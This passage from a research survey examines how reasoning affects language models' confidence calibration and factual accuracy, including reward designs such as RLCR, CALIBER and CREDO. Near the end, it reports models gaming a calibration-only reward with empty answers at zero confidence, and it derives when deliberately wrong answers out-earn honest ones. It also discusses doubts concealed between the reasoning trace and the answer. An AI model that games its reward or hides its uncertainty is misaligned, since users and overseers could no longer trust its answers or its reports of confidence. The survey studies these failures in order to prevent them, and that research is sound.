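Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden measure of confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* suggests that this is too strong, at least once a model has finished reasoning. The formula described earlier, which is fitted to a model's activations, also ranked answers better than stated confidence did. On named-entity questions, Qwen3-14B's AUROC was 0.913 with the formula and 0.812 with stated confidence. But the formula used activations from the end of the reasoning trace, so the trace could have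 produced the extra information, and self-sampling could still explain it.

If rival answers are what matter, a model could perhaps list them without reasoning. Tian and colleagues found early support for this. When ChatGPT gave four guesses with probabilities instead of a single guess, its ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. They compared this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider the opposite of what they believe.

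Newer models didn't benefit in the same way. In Yoon and colleagues' version of the test, listing four guesses raised AUROC on TriviaQA for all three ordinary models in the table above but also worsened their ECE. GLM-4's AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.737, and its ECE from 0.084 to 0.139. Listing alternatives seems to help a model rank its answers, but calibration may also depend on weighing them.

### When reasoning makes a model more confident

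Two 2025 studies suggest the opposite. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had labelled each one with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and had models predict them.

As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. On a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. The model labeled 41.7% of climate statements correctly without reasoning, 45.0% with a small budget, 35.7% at 768 tokens, and 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With only 300 statements, the rise to 45.0% could easily be chance.

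Predicting how confident experts are in a statement is a different task from judging one's own answers. A model that predicts "high confidence" for a statement the experts labelled "medium" has overestimated the experts' confidence, but it may still estimate very accurately how often its own predictions are right. The study shows that reasoning can lead a model to make stronger judgments about evidence, but not that it makes the model overconfident in its own answers.

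Search helped far more than reasoning did. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 48.7% of the labels correctly without search and 89.3% with it. Lacombe and colleagues infer that access to evidence is the main limit. That is plausible, but the IPCC's reports are public and print the label right after each statement, so the model may sometimes have looked up the label instead of weighing evidence.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked models how confident they were in their own answers to factual questions, so the results in *Thinking Out Loud* are harder to dismiss. They compared ordinary models with two kinds of reasoning model, one trained by SFT to imitate a stronger model's traces and the other given further reinforcement learning. For factual questions, they used FreshQA and SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions, and let models decline to answer. The table shows how many questions each model declined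 across both sets and how well its confidence scores performed on the SimpleQA questions it attempted.

| Model | Training | Declined | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary | 1,136 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation | 102 | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 103 | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 2,492 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
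| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 76 | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 63 | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 480 | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement | 81 | 0.324 | 0.705 |

The reasoning models almost never declined to answer. When the smaller ones answered questions that the ordinary models had declined, they were right less than 4% of the time. These extra answers explain only part of their poor calibration. On questions that both 14B models attempted, ECE was still higher for the model trained by imitation (0.692) than for the ordinary model (0.598).

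The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. On the questions both attempted, its ECE was 0.317, compared with 0.496 for DeepSeek-V3. Its accuracy was also seven percentage points higher, which could account for less than half of the difference in ECE.

All the models in this study reasoned before they answered, so the study compares kinds of training and does not measure the effect of reasoning itself. A small model trained to imitate a larger one may learn to sound like it while having less factual knowledge. Reasoning models also don't always decline fewer questions. Zeng and colleagues note that in OpenAI's tests on factual questions, its early reasoning model o1 declined more often than the ordinary GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

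### Why the same two models give opposite results

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model's ECE was much lower, while Zeng and colleagues found that it was higher. The studies used different prompts and response scales, but question difficulty is probably the main reason their results differ.

R1-Distill-Qwen answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of those in SimpleQA. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, it seldom gave a confidence below 55%. It used scores above that more carefully than Qwen2.5, which gave 85% or 95% to more than four fifths of its TriviaQA answers. This works well on questions the model usually gets right. But if a model never goes below 55% and only 7% of its answers are right, its ECE is at least 0.48, however carefully it chooses among the higher scores.

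Newer models have the same problem. In September 2026, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reported stated confidence for two reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. Qwen3-14B's ECE gets steadily worse as the questions get harder, though its AUROC doesn't:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.825 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.705 |
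| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.812 |

Qwen3-14B's ECE reached 0.661 on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 0.066. The other model, Ministral-3-8B, showed the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.247 on TriviaQA and 0.627 on EntityQuestions. Qwen3-14B's confidence scores on EntityQuestions were far too high, but they still ranked its answers well. Simple rescaling could lower the scores, but a correction fitted to TriviaQA would be much too small for the harder questions.

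### Some reasoning or more reasoning

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from conflating the effect of reasoning at all with the effect of reasoning for longer. The gains on factual questions come mostly from the first few hundred tokens. Across all of Podolak and Verma's questions, AUROC rose from 0.56 without reasoning to about 0.80 within 500 tokens, but only to 0.85 by 3,400. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to traces that had already finished, the extra reasoning brought no reliable improvement.

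*TRAPSBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about videos, including some unanswerable questions. Turning on reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at declining the unanswerable ones by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Reducing the reasoning budget of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed its calibration score (0.199 compared with 0.197). These results are only indirect support because the questions depend on visual perception rather than recall.

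The distinction doesn't explain why overconfidence grew between no reasoning and a few hundred tokens in Lacombe and colleagues' study, since Podolak and Verma saw the greatest benefit in that same range. The difference in task better explains these conflicting results.

Longer reasoning could also harm calibration if the model commits to an answer too early. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this "hypothesis lock-in". They assume that a model starts with one idea and that everything it writes afterwards tends to support that idea. As the supporting text accumulates, the model becomes more confident, but the chance that the first idea was right stays the same. This is almost the reverse of self-sampling, in which each new passage might bring up a rival answer.

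Their own evidence for it is weak. They predicted that calibration would improve with a little reasoning and then get worse. But when they gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, its ECE fell from 0.104 with a light reasoning budget to 0.050 with a medium one and 0.015 with the heaviest. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every budget. Both results can't be true of the same answers, because ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Gai and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that some models settle on an answer from the start supports the idea better.

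Both processes probably occur, and the type of question may affect which one dominates. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they worked on a question. On TriviaQA, calibration was comparatively good and changed little. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 before to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Logic problems require longer arguments than trivia questions do, and a long argument can look convincing even when one of its steps is wrong. These shifts aren't purely an effect of reasoning, though, because confidence before an answer and confidence after it estimate different things.

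The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on the confidence score used. In the appendix to their study of questions about images, Welch and colleagues report ECE for sixteen combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all sixteen, but worsened the calibration of word probabilities in most. It also changed which score was usually best calibrated, from word probabilities to agreement. Two studies of the same models and questions could therefore disagree about whether reasoning helps or harms calibration if one used only agreement and the other only word probabilities.

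## How reasoning models behave in long factual answers

Reasoning can affect the factual content of a long answer more than that of a short one, because the model also chooses what to mention. While planning the chemist's biography, a model might recall a prize it would otherwise have left out, or add one she never won. The trace might also contain doubts that don't appear in the finished biography.

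### Early reasoning models made more unsupported claims

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, compares two reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size. The researchers used six sets of long-answer prompts and checked the claims in the answers with VeriScore. GPT-4o also judged whether each reasoning model's answer was better than its ordinary counterpart's.

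| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | GPT-4o preferred it to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55% |

The reasoning models' precision was 13 and 10 points lower, yet GPT-4o usually preferred their answers. On the hardest FactBench prompts, QwQ won 75% of its comparisons with Qwen2.5, even though its precision was 46% and Qwen2.5's was 62%. People who don't check the facts might well prefer the same answers.

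The two reasoning models seem to have lost precision in different ways. On biographies, dividing the number of supported claims by precision suggests that QwQ made about 69 claims per answer and Qwen2.5 about 38. Each had only about ten supported claims, so nearly all of QwQ's extra claims were unsupported. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 both made about 60 claims, but R1 had 19 supported and V3 had 24, so length can't explain R1's lower precision.

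Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found a similar gap on short questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three of their factual benchmarks, by 3 to 8 points. Some of their results for small models look too low to take at face value. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B picked the correct answer from two candidates only 12% of the time, when guessing would get about 50%, so many of its responses may not have contained a usable choice.

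The Meta team suspects the reasoning models did worse because their developers focused reinforcement learning on maths and code. That is plausible, but the paired models differ in training as well as in reasoning.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, which allows a cleaner test. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA both ways and counted how many answers changed.

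| Model size | Wrong without reasoning, right with it | Right without reasoning, wrong with it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9 points |
| 4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 6.3 points |
| 8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 points |
| 14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 points |
| 32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0 points |

Reasoning gave every model a small net gain, but many answers changed from wrong to right and many from right to wrong. The 8B model lost about one in seven of the answers it had right without reasoning, and the 32B model lost about one in ten. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the models sample their answers and two runs without reasoning would also differ on some questions.

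In one example, a model asked which country administers Christmas Island correctly answered "Australia" without reasoning. With reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning traces that led to such errors often contained phrases like "Hmm, not sure" and "I'm getting confused". Without a count of the same phrases in traces that led to correct answers, it is hard to say whether they predict errors or are common in these models' reasoning generally.

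These questions are short. Long answers are harder to test this way because the two versions would make different claims. But if reasoning can replace a correct country with a wrong one, it could presumably do the same to a date in a biography.

### Rewarding factual reasoning

The Meta team then tried to train a model to reason more factually. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had it write ten reasoned answers to each of about 3,000 prompts, using two handwritten examples as a guide. SFT taught the model to imitate the most precise answer to each prompt. GRPO followed, with this reward:

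reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W.

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The team tried several weightings. The results are averages over the six sets of prompts, and the last column is GPT-4o's judgment.

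| Reward used in GRPO | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

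The reward for precision and detail gave the best factual scores, but its answers were the least popular because the model padded them with true but barely relevant statements. Adding relevance to the precision-only reward lowered precision by less than two points, and GPT-4o preferred the resulting model to the original. The paper presents the reward as a combination of all three terms, but its main results use only precision and relevance, with λ set to 0 to leave out detail.

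SFT alone raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5 per answer. Using DPO instead of GRPO after SFT gave almost the same precision as the main model (67.8%), but GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

Precision rose by 23 points in the main version, but this doesn't show that reasoning caused the gain. All the trained models reasoned before answering, so the experiment lacks the most useful control, a model trained with the same reward to answer without reasoning. The reward also depended on the format of the reasoning trace but not its content, and it didn't require a confidence score.

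The trained model's traces relied more on summarizing, defining and comparing, and less on exploration and backtracking, than traces from a dataset focused on maths and coding. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, considering alternatives and backtracking improved calibration the most. A model that learns to write more accurate answers may therefore not learn the reasoning that helps it judge their accuracy.

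Li and Ng's method, FSPO (Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization), rewards the reasoning trace as well as the final answer. They argue that rewarding only correct final answers gives a model too little to learn from. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt earns zero and training doesn't correct it. FSPO splits the trace into sentences and compares each with Wikipedia passages about the question. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

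GRPO gives every sentence of an output the same adjustment, but FSPO also reverses that adjustment for contradicted sentences in above-average outputs and supported sentences in below-average ones. After training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base improved from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 48% to 83% on the test with two candidate answers. FSPO did better on the latter test than GRPO did with the same reward but no reversals.

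Scoring each sentence could discourage useful doubt. Li and Ng treat exploratory remarks such as "Wait" as neutral, but "maybe she graduated in 1904" might count as a contradiction even if the model is about to reject that date. FSPO also needs evidence for each training question. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning methods for reducing factual errors depend on such external knowledge.

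Wang and colleagues instead compare the model's reasoned answers with its direct ones. For each training question, their method, MARGO, samples six answers with reasoning and two without, and puts all eight in one GRPO group. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and all six reasoned answers are wrong but both direct ones are right. If the group contained only the reasoned answers, every score would equal the group average and the model would learn nothing from them. In the mixed group, each reasoned answer gets an adjustment of −0.58 and each direct answer gets +1.73.

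MARGO raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six sets of short questions from 27.6% to 29.6%, compared with 27.9% for GRPO on reasoned answers alone. The gain depended on training with questions where the two modes gave clearly different results. In a test with Qwen3-4B, training on randomly chosen questions barely improved accuracy.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these models are small or old, so their results may not hold for current systems. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combined a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of incorrect claims in answers to real ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* includes the biographies from FActScore.

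| Model | Chat prompts, with search | Biographies, no search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 12.9% | 5.6% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 12.7% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-main (fast) | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking (reasoning) | 4.5% | 3.7% |

Without search, the older reasoning model o3 made over four times as many errors in biographies as GPT-4o. In the GPT-5 generation, the reasoning model made fewer errors than the fast model, gpt-5-main. Its answers to the chat prompts also contained more correct claims, an average of 7.2 compared with 5.9, so it didn't reduce errors by saying less. On the two LongFact sets, the GPT-5 models had about equal error rates, and all four models except o3 were below 2%.

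According to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, search reduced o3's error rate on biographies from 24.2% to 5.7% and gpt-5-thinking's from 3.7% to 1.0%. So a reasoning model that is unreliable from memory can still be quite accurate with search. gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking are separate models, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

OpenAI's more recent figures mostly compare successive models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 in conversations where users had reported mistakes. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that an updated Sol reduced factual error rates by about 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than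 Sol, with especially large improvements at very low reasoning settings. Newer models may therefore depend less on long reasoning to get their facts right.

Error rates also depend on how often a model declines to answer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was about the same.

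Reasoning made long answers less factual in several early reasoning models, but not in GPT-5, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

### Do doubts in the trace reach the answer?

Even an accurate model makes some false claims, and its trace could help a reader find them. Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, tested this with biographies from five DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The analysis had four steps:

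1. A language model removed planning sentences from the trace, such as notes on how to structure the biography.
2. It labelled each remaining sentence as high certainty, low certainty or speculation, based on its wording.
3. The FActScore pipeline split the trace and the biography into claims and checked them against Wikipedia.
4. A language model matched each claim in the biography to the sentences in the trace that supported it.

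The models were more likely to include a fact in the biography if the trace stated it with high certainty, but they included doubtful and speculative facts only a little less often. The wording of the trace also gave some indication of whether a fact was true, though only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. Xu calls these results preliminary and reports neither scores nor the number of biographies, so the size of the effects is unknown.

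Xu also tried using the doubts to filter claims. Removing claims whose only support in the trace was speculative or uncertain could raise precision, but it also shortened the biography. When the models judged whether their own claims were true, they did better with the claim alone than with the whole trace, which often misled them. However, a small separate classifier trained to predict whether claims were true did best when given both the claim and the matching sentences from the trace.

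These two findings are compatible. The classifier saw only the relevant sentences and had learned from labelled examples how much to trust them. A model rereading its whole trace had no such training, and may have treated the trace mainly as an argument for the claim. If so, a trace can help identify which claims to doubt, but a model needs to learn how to use it.

### Sounding unsure and being unsure

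A doubt in the trace is only useful if the wording reflects something real. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models' wording matches their internal confidence. For each step of a trace, they compared how decisive the wording sounded, D, with an estimate of internal confidence, C:

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|.

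Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the wording from 0 to 1, and its ratings of short texts had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. Internal confidence has no direct measure, so Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways:

- **DeepConf** uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Confidence is high when one token is far more likely than the rest.
- **RCC** (Recurrent Confidence Chain) combines token probabilities with the model's internal activations and carries doubt from earlier steps forward.
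- **Sampling consistency** restarts the model just before a step, generates ten continuations, and counts how many agree with the original step.

The study covered seven models and five sets of problems in maths, science, law and other reasoning tasks, but no biographies or similar long factual answers. For the two main models, average faithfulness on each set was between 0.65 and 0.79, depending on the estimator. A model could score higher than this even if you couldn't tell from its wording which steps it doubted. For example, if its internal confidence varied evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 and the decisiveness of its wording was always 0.7, its faithfulness would be 0.90.

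Rank correlation is more informative, and it varied by estimator. Across individual steps, the correlation between wording and internal confidence was 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with sampling consistency. QwQ-32B answered 65% of one set of multi-step reasoning problems correctly but only 11% of HLE, a set of expert-level questions. Its confidence on HLE was lower when measured by sampling consistency (0.70 compared with 0.81) but higher when measured by RCC (0.82 compared with 0.74). A claim that a model "knows" it is unsure therefore depends on how the researchers measured its uncertainty.

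Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after this training, while its internal confidence by RCC barely changed (0.91 to 0.93). Its faithfulness by the same measure fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The model had learned to sound hesitant without becoming less confident internally, perhaps by copying DeepSeek-R1's style.

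Hedging can make an overconfident model better calibrated even when it doesn't reflect the model's internal confidence, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Yoon and colleagues that hedges in a trace helped calibration. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its internal confidence is 0.9. If the decisiveness of its wording drops from 0.95 to 0.60, faithfulness falls from 0.95 to 0.70, but the wording now matches the model's accuracy.

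Prompting reasoning models to express uncertainty faithfully left their average faithfulness almost unchanged, although such prompts had helped ordinary models in earlier work.

Doubts can also disappear between the trace and the answer in commercial models. OpenAI uses an automated judge to check a model's reasoning for a behaviour it calls "concealed uncertainty". In simulated ChatGPT conversations, this behaviour was 10% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. For the chemist, a trace might contain "1902, or possibly 1904", while the biography gives only 1902. Ordinary training for accurate answers doesn't require the model to pass that doubt on, and a reward for stated confidence is one way to change that.

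## Rewards that train a model to state calibrated confidence after reasoning

Reinforcement learning usually gives a reasoning model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model's best guess for the year of the chemist's doctorate has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so training favors guessing even when the guess is probably wrong. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards, the model gave almost every answer a confidence above 0.9, although only 63% were right.

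### RLCR: paying for honesty and accuracy

Their alternative is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and then states a confidence q. With "correct" equal to 1 or 0,

reward = correct − (q − correct)².

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.01 at 0.1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

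p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so reporting the true probability maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer. If 1902 has a 60% chance of being right and 1904 has 30%, reporting those probabilities gives an expected reward of 0.36 for 1902 and 0.09 for 1904. Claiming a confidence of 0.95 in 1902 would cut its expected reward to 0.24.

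The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the paragraphs needed to answer them removed, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The classifier in the table is a second 7B model they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
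|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, then classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. It was less successful at ranking the answers by how likely they were to be correct. Its Brier score was 0.21, not far below the 0.235 that giving every answer a confidence of 0.62 would have produced. On the other datasets it ranked answers clearly better than the classifier did, but its confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The gain was also smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 with the correctness reward and 0.23 with RLCR.

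### How much the written analysis adds

RLCR changes both the reward and what the model writes before its confidence score. Damani and colleagues ran both trained models with and without the uncertainty analysis to separate the effects of these changes.

| Reward in training | Analysis before the score | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets: ECE | Tokens per HotpotQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
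| Correctness | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. The analysis helped a little each time and more than doubled the length of the RLCR model's output. All four versions still reasoned about the question, so the table measures only the effect of reasoning about confidence. That effect may be overstated for RLCR, because the model was trained with the analysis and then tested without it. A model trained without it might do better.

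The analyses were often poor. On maths problems they were mostly generic and seldom mentioned particular steps of the solution, yet RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Fine-tuning a model on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1 before applying RLCR raised AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78. Better analysis may have helped the model rank its answers, but a separate classifier that read only the solutions also reached 0.78.

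A further test suggests why. The researchers trained classifiers of three sizes to predict whether answers were right, using either RLCR's output with the confidence score removed or output that contained no analysis. The two smaller sizes did better with the analysis, but the 7B classifiers did about equally well with or without it. The analysis seems to spell out reasons for doubt that a capable enough classifier can already find in the solution.

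### Scores before and after thinking need different targets

Finlay and colleagues, who distinguished confidence before reasoning from confidence after it, built a training method on that distinction. CALIBER has the model state a score at both points and rewards each for a different target:

- The target before thinking is the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that are correct.
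- The target after thinking is 1 if this particular answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

If six of ten sampled answers about the doctorate are right, the early target is 0.6 for all ten responses. The late target is 1 for the six correct responses and 0 for the four incorrect ones. The reward for each score is 1 minus its squared distance from the target, and the model also earns a point for a correct answer.

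On maths problems, a 7B model trained with CALIBER had an ECE of 0.028 for its late score, compared with 0.092 for RLCR under the same conditions. On TriviaQA, which wasn't part of the training, the figures were 0.082 and 0.161. Swapping the two targets did not worsen the 7B model's calibration on maths, but it raised the model's ECE on TriviaQA to 0.128, and raised a 30B model's from 0.111 to 0.256. Matching the target to the moment of scoring therefore matters most on questions unlike those in training.

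Two of the baselines allow a comparison of trained scores with and without prior reasoning, which the LoVeC experiments lacked. Both used the share of correct samples as the target, but one stated its score before thinking and the other after answering.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.681 | 0.793 |
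| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.130 | 0.121 | 0.606 | 0.840 |
| 30B, maths | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.508 | 0.787 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.495 | 0.868 |

ECE barely differed, but the later scores ranked answers far better. This is good evidence that something between the two scores improves the ranking. Reasoning may not explain all of the improvement, because the later score also follows the answer, and seeing the answer could help even without a reasoning trace.

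The early score was also harder to train. If a model gives nearly the same early score in every response to a question, the rewards for that score hardly differ and GRPO gets little training signal. CALIBER avoids this by first training the early score alone. The baseline's AUROC of about 0.5 at 30B suggests its scores had become almost constant.

In CALIBER, thinking changed the confidence score only modestly. Outside maths, the 7B model's confidence rose by about 5 percentage points on average when its answer was right and fell by about 4 when it was wrong.

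### Scores that collapse to a few values

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence scores that the model outputs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three models before any such training and found that fewer than 5% of their responses had a confidence below 0.5. The training signal for a score is proportional to how often the model outputs it. If a model outputs 0.3 in one of every hundred responses and training samples eight responses per question, 0.3 appears for only about one question in thirteen.

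When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise during the run. The model mostly switched between a few high confidence scores. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This collapse onto a few scores seems to limit what a model can learn from RLCR, but RLCR still helped. In the final maths tests, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained one.

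The starting model may explain why the original RLCR results looked better. Damani and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B used the full range of scores after training, but their results for Qwen3-8B were much weaker.

The study's remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a greater variety of confidence scores before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a score halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness. If 60% of the responses are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then learns from a set in which every score is equally common, and it copies the reasoning only from correct responses.

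Starting RLCR from this model reduced ECE on maths from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. On general reasoning and factual questions, it reduced ECE from 0.312 to 0.182 but raised AUROC only from 0.694 to 0.713. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning ranked answers to these questions slightly worse than the untrained model did.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found the same collapse in models trained for maths and code. RLCR's scores gave users only 15 usable thresholds on maths and 12 on code. This would be a serious limitation in a long answer, because if 25 claims share three scores, a filter can only remove them in large groups.

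Their method, CREDO, doesn't have the model write a number. It reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low, and computes confidence from their probabilities at the point where the score would appear:

confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)).

This resembles P(True), except that training adjusts the two probabilities directly to match the facts. CREDO offered 372 thresholds on maths and 932 on code. Its AUROC on maths was 0.93 in one training run, compared with an average of 0.83 over three runs for RLCR. Like P(True), CREDO requires access to token probabilities.

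Fan and colleagues also trained a version without the written analysis of uncertainty, a control that the RLCR study lacked. On maths, ECE was almost the same with the analysis (0.094) as without it (0.096), but removing the analysis lowered AUROC from 0.933 to 0.902 and accuracy from 75.3% to 70.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the drop in AUROC could be partly chance. The ECE result still agrees with earlier evidence that writing about uncertainty barely improves ECE once the reward has trained the model to score its confidence.

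### The formula can invite deliberate mistakes

The squared penalty in RLCR (the Brier score) and the log score in LoVeC are both proper scoring rules. For a given answer, a proper scoring rule gives the highest expected reward to honest confidence, but it may also give a high reward to a bad answer. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration, accuracy fell to zero because the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated.

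Adding a reward for correctness solves this only if the calibration penalty isn't too large. Suppose the penalty has a weight k:

reward = correct − k(q − correct)².

An honest answer then earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 2 this is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so below that threshold it earns more reward than an honest attempt. RLCR's weight of 1 is the largest that avoids this problem. If a log penalty with a weight of 1 replaces the squared one, the deliberately wrong answer earns more reward whenever p is below about 0.65.

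*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions from HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and on the easy questions from the maths dataset DeepMath.

| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy |
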